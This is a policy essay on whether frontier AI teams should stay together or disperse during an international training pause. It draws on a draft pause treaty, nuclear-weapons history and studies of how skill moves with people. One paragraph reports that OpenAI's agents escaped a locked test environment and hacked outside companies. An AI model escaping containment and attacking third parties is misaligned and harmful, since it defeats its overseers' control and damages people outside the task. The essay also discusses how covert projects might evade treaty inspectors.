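# Keeping frontier AI teams together or letting them disperse during a training pause

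## What a training pause would mean for the people who build frontier AI

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. To train a model, a program adjusts its parameters, the billions or trillions of numbers inside it, until the model performs better. In pre-training, the model learns general patterns from large amounts of text and other data. Post-training then shapes it for particular tasks and behaviour. A large run uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Researchers choose the data and methods, engineers spread the calculation over the chips, and someone has to notice when a run is going wrong and know what to do about it. A frontier AI team is the group of researchers and engineers who together can train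 a frontier model.

A training pause is an agreed halt, by treaty or between companies, to training AI systems more capable than a set limit. Existing models would keep running, but the teams that made them would lose their main work. Governments could pay each team to stay together or let its members take other jobs. A team that stays together seems easier to monitor and quicker to resume training. If it disperses, its skill should fade, but its members take what they know to employers who are harder to monitor. These are all assumptions, and none is obviously true.

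### What a pause would forbid and what it would leave

Most of the public argument in 2026 has been about "pacing" rather than a pause. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction reach AI above a specified capability level. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training". A team still has frontier work under pacing, though less of it, but has none during a pause.

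The fullest draft of a pause treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a likely cause of human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles with commentary. The United States and China would lead the coalition, each with a veto, and the halt could last decades. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can predict that with confidence before training it, so they limit computation instead. They measure it in floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps that make up training.

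The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 operations. For a run between 10^22 and 10^24, the developer would have to report code and data beforehand, use only techniques on an approved list, and obtain written consent from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs would need no permission. The draft would separately cap further training of existing models at 10^23 operations, since developers have released many of them openly and cannot recall them.

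These ceilings are low. DeepSeek-V3, which Scher and colleagues place near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 operations by 2025, beginning with GPT-4. Under this treaty, a frontier team could not lawfully do the training runs it exists to do.

To enforce the ceilings, states would have to bring every large cluster of AI chips into declared facilities within 120 days, so that inspectors could check what the chips were doing. "Large" means more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. This threshold fits the training limits because 16 H100s, running at half their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate they pass 10^22 operations in roughly a week but need two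 years to reach 10^24, so a hidden cluster of that size would not be much use for cheating. States would also track the production and sale of new chips.

Limits on chips and training runs would not be enough by themselves, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 operations today would need only 10^22 in a little over four years, and its developer could then train it without telling anyone. The draft therefore also restricts research on training across many unmonitored sites, better training methods for general-purpose systems, more efficient AI chips, and better ways to make those chips. An international technical body would decide which of this research states must monitor and which they must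 prohibit. The ban would also cover teaching, publishing and funding prohibited research.

The research articles affect people most directly, because they would force a company's pre-training group to work on a different subject. Without them, the company could keep the group together on small experiments until the pause ended.

Much other work would remain. Companies could keep serving existing models to customers and could build systems for medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science or climate modelling, so long as these systems did not advance general capabilities. The technical body could authorise larger training runs for purposes such as safety evaluation and self-driving vehicles. Safety research would matter more than before, because one suggested condition for lifting the restrictions is that alignment research (making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend)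 has a record of solving problems over years.

It is unclear how many frontier staff this work could absorb. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) illustrates how a company might shift its chips under a slowdown. Capabilities research falls from 64% of computing to 19%, serving customers rises from 19% to 51%, and other research, including safety, rises from 4% to 11%. These percentages are invented, assume a milder policy than a pause, and describe chips, which are easier to reassign than people. An engineer who keeps clusters running could move to serving customers with little retraining, but a specialist in pre-training methods might find no permitted work that resembles their old job. Even the engineer would have to be careful, because the drafters want to stop advances in the algorithms for running models as well as those for training them.

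### How many people

Scher and colleagues estimate the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000. They started with the 2,708 contributors credited on six model announcements and papers: 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, 559 for Meta's Llama 3, 199 for DeepSeek-V3, 177 for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 168 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. They then rounded up generously because Anthropic, xAI and others do not publish comparable lists.

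The count of 5,000 is rough and best read as "several thousand". Companies differ in whom they credit, and a long list may include people who spent a week on the project. The lists also date from different years, none later than 2025.

The number of people a frontier project could not do without is probably much smaller, but the evidence for it is weaker. Scher and colleagues report a common belief that the number is in the hundreds, citing only a 2025 interview with David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab. Luan said the number of people he would trust with a giant computing budget to develop a frontier model was "sub-150". This is one executive's view of whom he would hire to lead, and it does not show that 150 people could do the work without the thousands around them, or that the next 150 could not learn to do it.

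Broader counts give much larger groups. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, though many of them have presumably never worked on a frontier model. The main chip companies employ roughly a million people, but only a small part of them are core technical staff. Overall, the drafters think "thousands or tens of thousands" of people have the skills to contribute to the research they would restrict.

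A government could know a group of 150 people by name and pay them almost anything. It could pay 5,000 people too, with some political difficulty, but following what each of them does all day would be much harder. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of its internal code, which could mean that a forbidden project needs fewer people than the 2025 counts suggest.

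### Where politics stands in December 2026

No international training pause is in force, but in the past year the idea has spread from academics and campaigners to the AI companies themselves. In June Anthropic became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. On July 21 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause its own model training. OpenAI acted alone, not as part of an agreement. The halt is still relevant here because it suspended a frontier team's main work, but Axios did not report how long it lasted or what the training staff did in the meantime.

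The same month, employees of the frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that gathered 1,386 signatures. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical and political tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They wanted the option to slow down but did not call for a halt.

Company leaders have mostly stopped short of supporting a pause. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's September plan for pacing, but doubts that the industry should police itself. In November Amodei went further, proposing principles for legislation that included speed limits on AI that builds its own successors, but he still called stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Lifland (2026) replied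 on December 1 in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that a pause would be a blunder because progress would later resume from a worse position.

Governments have agreed to much less. On September 29, six AI companies and President Trump signed a voluntary, legally non-binding accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", which is close to the opposite of a pause.

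In September the United States and China held their first dialogue on AI as part of trade talks, China's commerce ministry confirmed (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (ChinaTechNews.com, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026). That agreement covers the command of weapons and does not limit training. MIRI sketches a path to a treaty in which channels between officials come early and verifiable limits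 on training come later, which would put the two countries near the beginning.

### Two policies and four premises

Almost nobody has written about what to do with the teams. MIRI's drafters mention that technical experts may become unemployed, suggest both incentives and penalties to keep them away from forbidden research, and would let inspectors monitor former researchers' employment. The drafters consider researchers individually and do not ask whether colleagues should stay together, so most of the evidence has to come from analogies with other fields.

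One policy is to keep intact teams, each under one employer throughout the pause, whether idle or moved to permitted work. Retention stipends, which pay idled staff on condition that they stay, would serve this end. The other policy is dispersal: members leave for separate employers, countries or occupations. A government could allow that outright, or soften it with national garden leave (a period in which the state backs pay for former frontier staff, who may not do frontier work for anyone) or with a registry of where they work. The choice between the two policies rests on four premises:

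- Intact teams are easier to monitor.
- Intact teams restart faster.
- Dispersal speeds skill decay.
- Dispersal spreads know-how.

One argument for keeping a team together is that it would be easier to monitor. A verification authority, the body that checks compliance for the parties, would have one payroll to examine and one workplace in which to interview staff or post auditors. But this works best when the employer and its government are honest. A state that wanted to continue forbidden work in secret would find it easier with a team already assembled and a respectable official task as cover.

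A team that stays together can restart faster, which can be a reason to keep it together or to let it disperse. If the parties end the pause by agreement, they may want experienced people who still work well together, and a long restart time (from the decision to resume until the team works at its former level) is a drawback. If one party breaks the agreement, the same readiness shortens its breakout time, the interval before it reaches a forbidden capability. The treaty's drafters have to decide which of these endings to plan for, and they may well guess wrong.

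Skill decay is the loss of individual or collective ability when people stop practising or their colleagues leave. Dispersal is useful as a safeguard only if a scattered team loses ability noticeably faster than an intact team that has also stopped doing frontier training. The difference could be small if the scattered members keep doing similar work elsewhere or can be hired back within weeks.

Dispersal could spread know-how, because people who leave can teach their new employers, some of them perhaps in countries outside the agreement. How much it spreads depends on whether frontier skill is held mainly by groups or by individuals. If the skill consists mainly of a group's working habits, breaking up the group destroys much of it and spreads little. If individuals hold most of it, little is lost, and each person who leaves can put their share to use elsewhere. The truth is probably a mixture,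 with ideas spreading more easily than the ability to carry them out, and how much dispersal would slow anyone down depends on the balance between the two.

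## Where the know-how sits: in people, teams, records and AI systems

At a company that trains frontier models, some of the know-how is individual skill and some is shared routine, such as who checks what, whose judgement the others trust, and how a problem reaches the person who can solve it. Written records, above all the training code, hold much of the rest, and AI systems that can do research hold a growing share. Keeping a team together would mainly protect the shared routines, so it matters how much of the know-how they make up.

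### An unstable training run

Suppose a company is several weeks into a large training run. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training data, has been falling smoothly, but one night it jumps and stays high. The cause might be a batch of corrupted text, a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model's parameters) that is too high for this stage, rounding error in low-precision arithmetic, or one faulty chip among thousands that returns wrong numbers without crashing. A common first remedy is to go back to a checkpoint (a saved copy of the partly trained model) and skip the data that came just before the jump. If the data was not the cause, the loss may jump again two days later, and the company will have wasted two days of time on a very expensive cluster.

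An engineer who has seen several such failures may know from the shape of the curve where to look first but be unable to explain how they know. This is tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* uses the definition by Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, two social scientists at the University of Edinburgh: "knowledge that has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". People pass it on mainly by working side by side. Explicit knowledge is knowledge they can put into words or symbols and copy.

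One engineer can rarely diagnose a fault in a training run alone. The person who prepared the data, the person who wrote the software linking the chips and someone with the authority to stop the run have to share what they know quickly, and it helps if they know whose hunches have been right before. They also have the code, the checkpoints and the logs of earlier runs. Training code is a better record than most crafts have, because a computer can execute it exactly, but logs seldom include the explanations that people considered and dropped. An AI system with access to all this can read far more of it than a person can, and can run small tests overnight. Its judgement is harder to rely on when a fault appears only at full scale, because there are few past cases to learn from and each wrong guess is expensive.

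The table shows how we would expect a pause to affect each store of know-how, without yet looking at any measurements. A model's weights are the parameter values that training produced.

| Store of know-how | If the team stays together | If the team scatters |
|---|---|---|
| Individual skill | Lasts for a time, then fades without large runs to practise on | Also lasts for a time, and longer in a similar job |
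| Shared routines | Mostly last, though some colleagues resign and new work brings new habits | Mostly disappear, unless a group moves together |
| Records and code | Last, with people at hand who can interpret them | Last if the company or the state keeps them, but fewer people can interpret them |
| AI systems | Last as long as someone keeps the weights and the chips to run them | The same |

### Could the world forget how to build the bomb?

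The best-developed argument that technical know-how can die out concerns nuclear weapons. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) called the common belief that nobody can uninvent the bomb largely wrong. They argued that textbook physics would survive disarmament, but that designing and building a weapon also takes tacit knowledge, which dies with its holders unless they train successors. Anyone who wanted the bomb after that would have to repeat something like the original invention. The full argument is a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996).

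Part of their evidence is that the physicists of the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, badly underestimated the job. By early 1943 they had the idea of the bomb and a good deal of the nuclear physics. Robert Oppenheimer, who became director of the Los Alamos laboratory, had thought about six people could solve the theoretical problems, and the first plan for the laboratory provided for fewer than 50. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Much of the extra work was engineering, such as casting high explosive without cracks or bubbles, or finding a crucible that could hold molten plutonium.

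MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed more than 40 current and retired staff at Los Alamos and its sister laboratory, Livermore. By the late 1980s the designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they regarded these as approximations and relied on judgement for the rest. They thought a prediction pretty good if the explosion came within 25% of it. A new designer needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to learn the whole job, and the interviewees estimated that the country had between 50 and 70 good designers. One designer had tried to write the knowledge down in a classified textbook and failed. The judgement was also collective, since senior colleagues reviewed every design before it went into production.

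The history of countries that tried to copy the American bomb also supports this. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description and diagram of the plutonium weapon. The Soviet team had Stalin's full backing but still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Yuli Khariton, who led the work, first asked for 70 people but ended up needing many times that number.

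The closest parallel to a scattered AI team is Britain's atomic bomb project. More than 20 British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and after the war they helped to compile a manual from memory. Britain still needed five years to build a bomb, and by 1952 it had more than 1,000 staff working on the weapon alone. The returning scientists could list the bomb's components and explain its principles, but each had seen only part of the work, and none knew how to make the crucibles needed to build it.

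MacKenzie and Spinardi raise most of the objections themselves. All of these countries also had to produce their own plutonium or uranium, so nobody can tell how long the design work alone would have taken. Some of the designers had a motive to stress judgement, because they opposed a ban on nuclear tests, although colleagues who favoured a ban agreed with them about tacit knowledge. The first tests of the later nuclear powers all seem to have worked, which counts against the view that the skill can pass only from person to person.

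Later programmes also had short cuts. They knew that a bomb was possible and which designs had worked. They could recruit from nuclear power or conventional explosives, and buy equipment that the Americans had to invent. Buying equipment was not always enough. Iraq acquired furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western companies but still had no bomb by 1991, some 15 years after it seems to have started. But a group content with a crude device might need much less skill than any of these states. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that published knowledge and ordinary tools would be enough for anyone who had the nuclear material. He later co-wrote a more cautious analysis, and MacKenzie and Spinardi leave the possibility open.

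So their final claim is more modest than "uninvention" suggests. Having to rebuild tacit knowledge slows a return to the bomb and gives other countries longer to notice. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) likewise treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part of dismantling a weapons complex, alongside the loss of materials and institutions.

Lost know-how is probably easier to rebuild in AI than in nuclear weapons. Several companies have already shown that frontier models are possible, some have published much of their method, and permitted work such as serving models or training small ones would maintain related skills. Code can also be copied exactly, unlike castings, which may differ even when they come from the same mould. Dispersal is therefore likely to delay an AI project, though probably by less than the same loss delayed the bomb programmes.

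Another episode in the chapter suggests that teams can lose judgement even when they stay together. In 1958 the United States began a voluntary halt to nuclear tests that lasted three years. The laboratories stayed open, though some senior people left towards the end. Staff who lived through it recalled that their colleagues came to trust the computer programs too much. After the halt, an underground test showed that they had severely underestimated how ageing affected some weapons. An AI team kept on full pay during a pause could make the same mistake. Even if it kept its people, code and weekly meetings, it might lose its sense of when a prediction is wrong, because only large runs would expose the errors.

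### How much performance belongs to the team

We cannot use nuclear history to separate a person's skill from that of the people around them. Studies of surgeons and stock analysts come closer to doing this, because both work for more than one employer and leave a record of their results.

Huckman and Pisano (2006), in *The Firm Specificity of Individual Performance*, studied cardiac surgeons who operated at several hospitals. According to the summary quoted by Healthcare Economist (2009), the quality of a surgeon's work at a hospital improved significantly with the number of recent operations there, but not with the number elsewhere. If practice simply made the surgeon better, operations at one hospital should also have improved results at the others.

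The likely reason is familiarity with the hospital's assets, though Huckman and Pisano call their evidence for this preliminary. "Assets" could cover the nurses, the equipment and the hospital's way of doing things. Practice elsewhere may still have helped a little, since a statistically insignificant effect need not be zero. The study also measures the gain from recent practice among already qualified surgeons, so it does not show that most of a surgeon's ability is tied to one hospital.

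*The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) examined what happened when star stock analysts, who study companies and advise investors on their shares, changed employer. It followed 1,052 of them at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996. Of those who moved, 46% did poorly in the following year. Performance fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered five years later. The groups that the stars joined also worked less well.

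A CBS News summary of the article attributes 30% of a star's performance to the individual and 70% to the company. That ratio is hard to apply to know-how in AI, because the company's 70% includes its reputation, computer systems, leadership and training as well as the chemistry of the team. An analyst who leaves a famous bank, for example, also loses the bank's name, which has little to do with know-how.

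*Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) comes closer to isolating the effect of colleagues. Star analysts who changed employer did worse for at least five years, and the fall was largest for those who moved alone or joined a less capable firm. Those who moved between equally capable firms did worse for only two years. Performance did not decline significantly for analysts who took team members with them or for those who joined a more capable firm. The analysts chose whether to move and with whom, so the groups that left together may have been unusually good. Even so, the pattern matches the surgeons' results, with people doing best among colleagues and tools they know.

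For a pause, this suggests that whether people leave together matters more than how many leave. Ten members of a pre-training group who take ten separate jobs would lose most of their shared routines. If one employer hired all ten, they would keep those routines, and dispersal would do little except move a working team. The strength of the new employer matters too. Most lawful employers during a pause would have no frontier cluster or recent frontier code, so a researcher who joined one alone would resemble the analysts who fared worst. A covert project with good chips and a few former colleagues would offer much better conditions.

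However, the surgeons and analysts in these studies kept practising their profession throughout, so the results show what people lose by changing surroundings but don't measure the effect of stopping work.

### How much AI systems already hold

All this evidence comes from fields where people did the work. In AI research, AI systems are doing a growing share of the work, and the change is fast enough to matter for any pause that governments might negotiate in the next few years.

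METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the change with a "time horizon". A model with a one-hour horizon completes, half the time, tasks that take a skilled person an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. METR finds that horizons on its largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

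Diagnosing an unstable training run is harder than most of these tasks. Checking a diagnosis requires restarting the run and waiting, and the evidence may be spread across data, software and hardware that different people look after. But METR also found that AI systems had improved on tasks that are hard to score, so humans may not be the only ones able to make this kind of judgement for long.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The figure doesn't distinguish a one-line instruction from a day of redesign, or a leading researcher from a competent engineer hired last month. It does suggest that most of the work, as the company then organised it, would have stopped without human staff.

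In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026), who also led the work on MIRI's draft treaty, points out that most AI research now needs both human experts and computing power, but will need only computing power once AI systems are capable enough at the research. Anyone who has such a system can copy it as often as their chips allow, and smaller models can run on consumer hardware, where inspectors would struggle to find them. Scher thinks that by the time an agreement takes effect, AI systems will probably do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it.

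Besides computing power, a covert project would need the weights of a capable model, as Scher notes elsewhere in the paper. How much computing power it would need depends on the stage of the research. About half the algorithmic innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Eight is half the number at which MIRI's draft would require a cluster to move into a declared facility. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and several of the most important innovations give different benefits at different scales. A hidden group of AI researchers could therefore produce ideas much faster than it could test them properly, and large tests are easier to detect.

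### Why weights and code matter as much as staff

The more AI systems can do, the less a government achieves by keeping teams together or letting them disperse. If AI systems already do most of the research, a different group with the same models, code and chips might restart nearly as quickly as the original team, so a government that kept the team together for a quick restart may have paid to preserve something it could replace. Monitoring the team also provides less assurance, because a covert project might need nobody from it.

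Dispersing a team also achieves less when AI systems hold much of its know-how, because stored weights do not fade through lack of practice. A company that lost nine-tenths of its researchers but kept its models could put the remaining tenth in charge of thousands of AI workers. The main danger of dispersal shrinks too, since a former employee has less to teach an employer that already runs a capable model. The decision about staff therefore matters less than it would have in 2023. It would still matter if a pause began now, because people still steer most changes to the code and the judgement needed for large runs is scarce enough to be worth either keeping together or dispersing.

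The decision about stored material has higher stakes than the decision about staff. Under a pause like the one MIRI proposes, companies would keep their model weights, which they need to serve existing models. They would presumably also keep their training code, checkpoints, data and logs of past runs. An intact team that lost all of this would have to rebuild a great deal before it could train anything, while a small group of newcomers who had it, and enough chips, might get a long way. A government that pays staff to stay, or to stay away, would also have to decide who may keep copies of this material and who may access it.

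Scher lists several relevant controls. Inspectors could run automated checks on models' inputs and outputs for forbidden research, and let only approved models run on monitored chips. Companies could protect their weights and private methods more tightly. Closely monitoring an AI system also raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring a person.

None of these controls is secure yet. Checks on monitored chips don't cover hidden ones, and users can disguise forbidden work as something permitted. Scher doubts that corporate security would withstand a well-resourced state, and notes that the secrets behind better algorithms are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to protect. Even perfect security would not take back what is already public. Scher estimates that open-source knowledge is perhaps several months behind the frontier, so a project without stolen weights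 or former frontier staff would still start from that level.

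## How quickly an intact team could restart

Keeping a team together shortens its restart time, but the effect on breakout time is less certain. Breakout time usually includes both the restart and the research and training needed to pass the limit. If the limit is far below the dangerous level, a team could restart within weeks and still need years to reach anything forbidden. If the limit is close to the dangerous level, a violator might reach that level with half the old team, and so break out before the team had fully restarted.

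The other parties have less time to respond than the full breakout time, because they first have to notice the violation. Suppose a violator needs 12 months and the others notice after eight, which leaves them four months to respond. If an intact team saves the violator three months and the others still notice after eight, they have one month.

### The slowest preparation sets the pace

To restart, a company needs chips, code and data, and staff. It can prepare most of these side by side, so the slowest one largely decides the date. After that comes a shakedown period, in which people find out what no longer works:

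restart time = longest of (chips, code and data, staff) + shakedown

The figures in this table are invented and given in months. They are based on the assumption that a company whose team has dispersed needs nine months to rehire and a longer shakedown than a company whose team is intact.

| Situation | Chips | Code and data | Staff | Shakedown | Restart time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips ready, intact team | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
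| Chips ready, dispersed team | 1 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| Chips dismantled, intact team | 18 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 19 |
| Chips dismantled, dispersed team | 18 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 20 |

Keeping the team together saves eight months if the chips are ready to use. If the company has to buy and install new chips, it saves one month, because the team would spend most of the time waiting for them.

Some preparations depend on others. If the company had deleted its training code, for instance, it would need people in place before it could start rewriting it. If the rewrite took six months and chips were ready, the intact team would restart after eight months and the dispersed team after 17. If the chips were gone, the totals would stay at 19 and 20 months, because both teams could finish the code before the hardware arrived.

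MIRI's draft treaty would produce something close to the first two rows, because the chips in its declared facilities would stay in use. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips will eventually make inspection easier, but they would start by giving inspectors continuous physical access. A government that expelled the inspectors would therefore have large working clusters almost at once. Assembling staff could well be the slowest part of its restart, and keeping a team together makes the most difference in that case.

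### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

No AI company has gone through a long halt and restart. The closest case is the 34-month moratorium on nuclear tests observed by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. The analogy is imperfect because the weapons laboratories kept designing bombs during the moratorium, whereas a training pause like the one MIRI proposes would also restrict research.

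At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced a halt to its nuclear tests, which put Washington under great political pressure, according to the National Security Archive. In August President Eisenhower announced that the United States would stop testing for a year from October 31 while the powers negotiated a treaty. The Soviet Union, which had resumed testing in September, stopped again after a test on November 3. The halt then continued through a series of public pledges, without a treaty.

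The announcement set off a rush to test. *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985) reports that the United States fired 37 devices in Nevada between September 12 and October 30, up from the 11 in an earlier plan. Another was still hanging in the air, unfired, at midnight. William Ogle, a physicist who led the test division at Los Alamos, interviewed more than 70 participants for the book.

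Eisenhower asked the laboratory directors by letter to continue weapons research with their "current vigor and devotion". The Atomic Energy Commission, which oversaw the laboratories, had already suggested that staff could fill a year or two by analysing data from earlier tests, doing more basic research, and designing explosives for Plowshare, a programme to use nuclear explosions for civil purposes such as digging harbours. Plowshare needed similar designs and much the same instruments as weapons work, and some of its staff also belonged to the weapons test organisation. Ogle writes that it would have been very simple to conduct weapons tests under the guise of Plowshare, though people in the field could not properly admit this.

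Other staff moved to work on nuclear rockets or to Vela, a research programme on detecting foreign nuclear tests. Vela also paid for tunnels in Nevada that could hold weapons tests, so work meant to make a test ban verifiable helped keep the country ready to test. An AI pause could have the same effect if frontier staff moved to evaluating models or building tools for inspectors, since both jobs would exercise some of the skills needed to train models.

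The laboratories kept many of their people, though accounts differ on how many. In mid-1959 Los Alamos planned to move about a tenth of its testing staff to other programmes. Ogle thought that most of the experienced staff had stayed to the end. Robert Thorn, the deputy director of Los Alamos, told Congress in 1985 that the weapons programme had lost many people, but he was arguing against a test ban. The four colleagues who finished Ogle's book after his death wrote that there was a severe slump and test staff dispersed, but the laboratories then regrouped. They thought the country was better prepared to resume underground tests in late 1961 than a year earlier.

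The Pacific test site fared much worse. The Army had 1,000 people at Eniwetok, the main proving ground, at the end of 1958, but fewer than 400 by the following July and only 20 by December 1959. The military task force that had run the Pacific tests shrank as well. Officials expected public fear of fallout to rule out atmospheric tests for good, and they wanted to save money.

Much less is on record about the Soviet laboratories. The Nuclear Threat Initiative dates the first test tunnels on the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya to 1960, but the Soviet Union did not test in them until 1964. The stronger evidence of preparation is from the summer of 1961. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, Nikita Khrushchev told Andrei Sakharov, the senior weapon designer, on July 10 to build a 100-megaton bomb for a test series due to begin in September. Sakharov returned to the design laboratory and picked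 four people for the job. PRoAtom, a Russian publication on the nuclear industry, also places the final decision to resume testing in July.

At the end of August the Soviet government announced in a broadcast that it would test again, and the first explosion came 49 hours later, by Time magazine's count. John Foster, a former director of the Livermore laboratory, writes in the foreword to Ogle's book that 45 tests followed in 65 days, 14 of them above a megaton. The Nuclear Weapon Archive ranks the series as the largest in history by total yield.

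An experienced laboratory built Sakharov's device, the most powerful bomb ever made, within 16 weeks of Khrushchev's order. *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein, 2021) recounts how a bomber dropped it over Novaya Zemlya on October 30. Foster puts its yield at 63 megatons, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives 50.

### How prepared the United States was

The first American test came on September 15, two weeks after the first Soviet one. Ogle believed Los Alamos could have tested on September 10 or 11, but President Kennedy wanted a larger Livermore test to go first so that foreign observers would feel it.

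Despite this speed, the preparations had serious gaps. In July General Austin Betts, the Commission's head of weapons work, was under instructions to do nothing that the press might notice. For the same reason, by the end of August nobody had drilled new test holes or ordered the special cable that carries measurements out of an underground explosion. On August 17 Betts estimated that the laboratories could carry out perhaps four tests with reasonable assurance of useful data. The country had plenty of physicists and several finished devices, but the shortage of cable might delay the other tests by months.

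When permission came, Betts put meeting the date ahead of getting good measurements. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, replied that the laboratory's senior staff thought the procedure "insane", partly because the Soviet Union had not yet fired anything. Betts and the laboratory eventually agreed on 15 tests, to run until mid-February 1962. This was much slower than the 37 tests in the seven weeks before the halt, although many of those had been small safety tests, and underground tests take longer to prepare.

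The United States did not resume atmospheric tests until late April 1962, nearly eight months after the Soviet announcement. One high-altitude test, Bluegill, succeeded only on the fourth attempt, in October, after trouble with the tracking equipment and a rocket that burned on its launch pad. The American restart took about two weeks if measured to the first explosion of any kind, but closer to a year if measured to when the organisation could again do everything it did before.

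### Intact staff and secret preparation

The Soviet Union resumed testing within 49 hours of announcing that it would, but it had prepared beforehand. Khrushchev had made the decision at least seven weeks before the announcement, and a series of 45 tests needs bombs, aircraft, instruments and crews in place before it begins. Foster saw every sign of "careful and deliberate preparation". The United States had also kept its laboratories together, so that alone doesn't explain the Soviet Union's quick restart. The Soviet Union's main advantage was that it chose the date and prepared in secret.

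The two American restarts help to separate the effect of keeping staff from the effect of keeping equipment. Much the same laboratories took two weeks to resume testing where they had tunnels, and almost eight months where they had lost the site and the organisation that ran it. This fits the example of the dismantled chips, but equipment explains only part of the gap. In early September the Commission's general manager estimated that tests outside the continental United States would need at least three months of preparation, and Kennedy then waited until spring to authorise them. Ogle doubted that keeping Eniwetok open would have made the Pacific tests happen any sooner.

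We can't tell from the moratorium how many weeks the staff saved, because there was no comparable case in which the tunnels were ready but the staff had scattered. The colleagues who finished Ogle's book call the availability of experienced people crucial, and attribute it to luck more than planning. They were veterans of the programme who wanted testing to continue, which may have biased their account. Still, two weeks is too short to recruit anyone, so a response that fast must have depended on people who were already there.

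A covert restart in AI could follow the Soviet pattern. While officially doing permitted work, an intact team could choose data, write code and plan a large run in detail without running any forbidden training. The visible part of the restart would then be very short. A dispersed team could do some of this too, but its members would have to coordinate across several employers and would each need a reason to be in touch.

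### The safeguards attached to the test bans

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff remembered that the Soviet Union had suddenly resumed testing in 1961, and during the Senate hearings they insisted on four safeguards. The Kennedy administration promised that the country would maintain strong weapons laboratories, run a vigorous programme of underground tests, remain ready to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and monitor what other countries did.

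At first the government took the promise of readiness seriously. The Air Force fitted out several NC-135 aircraft as flying laboratories and set aside others to drop bombs and sample the clouds. Veterans of the 1962 tests took part in regular exercises. But a return to atmospheric testing seemed less and less likely, and other programmes competed for the money. By 1975 the readiness programme had effectively ended, after the Air Force withdrew its support and President Ford deleted the word "promptly" from the safeguard. Ten years later, Ogle's colleagues wrote, almost no one with the relevant experience was left.

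The laboratories themselves survived because they had underground tests to do. Ogle's colleagues concluded that a country can respond quickly only if essential people and equipment stay busy with closely related, clearly useful work. If the aim is a quick restart, this favours moving an AI team to permitted work over paying it to sit idle.

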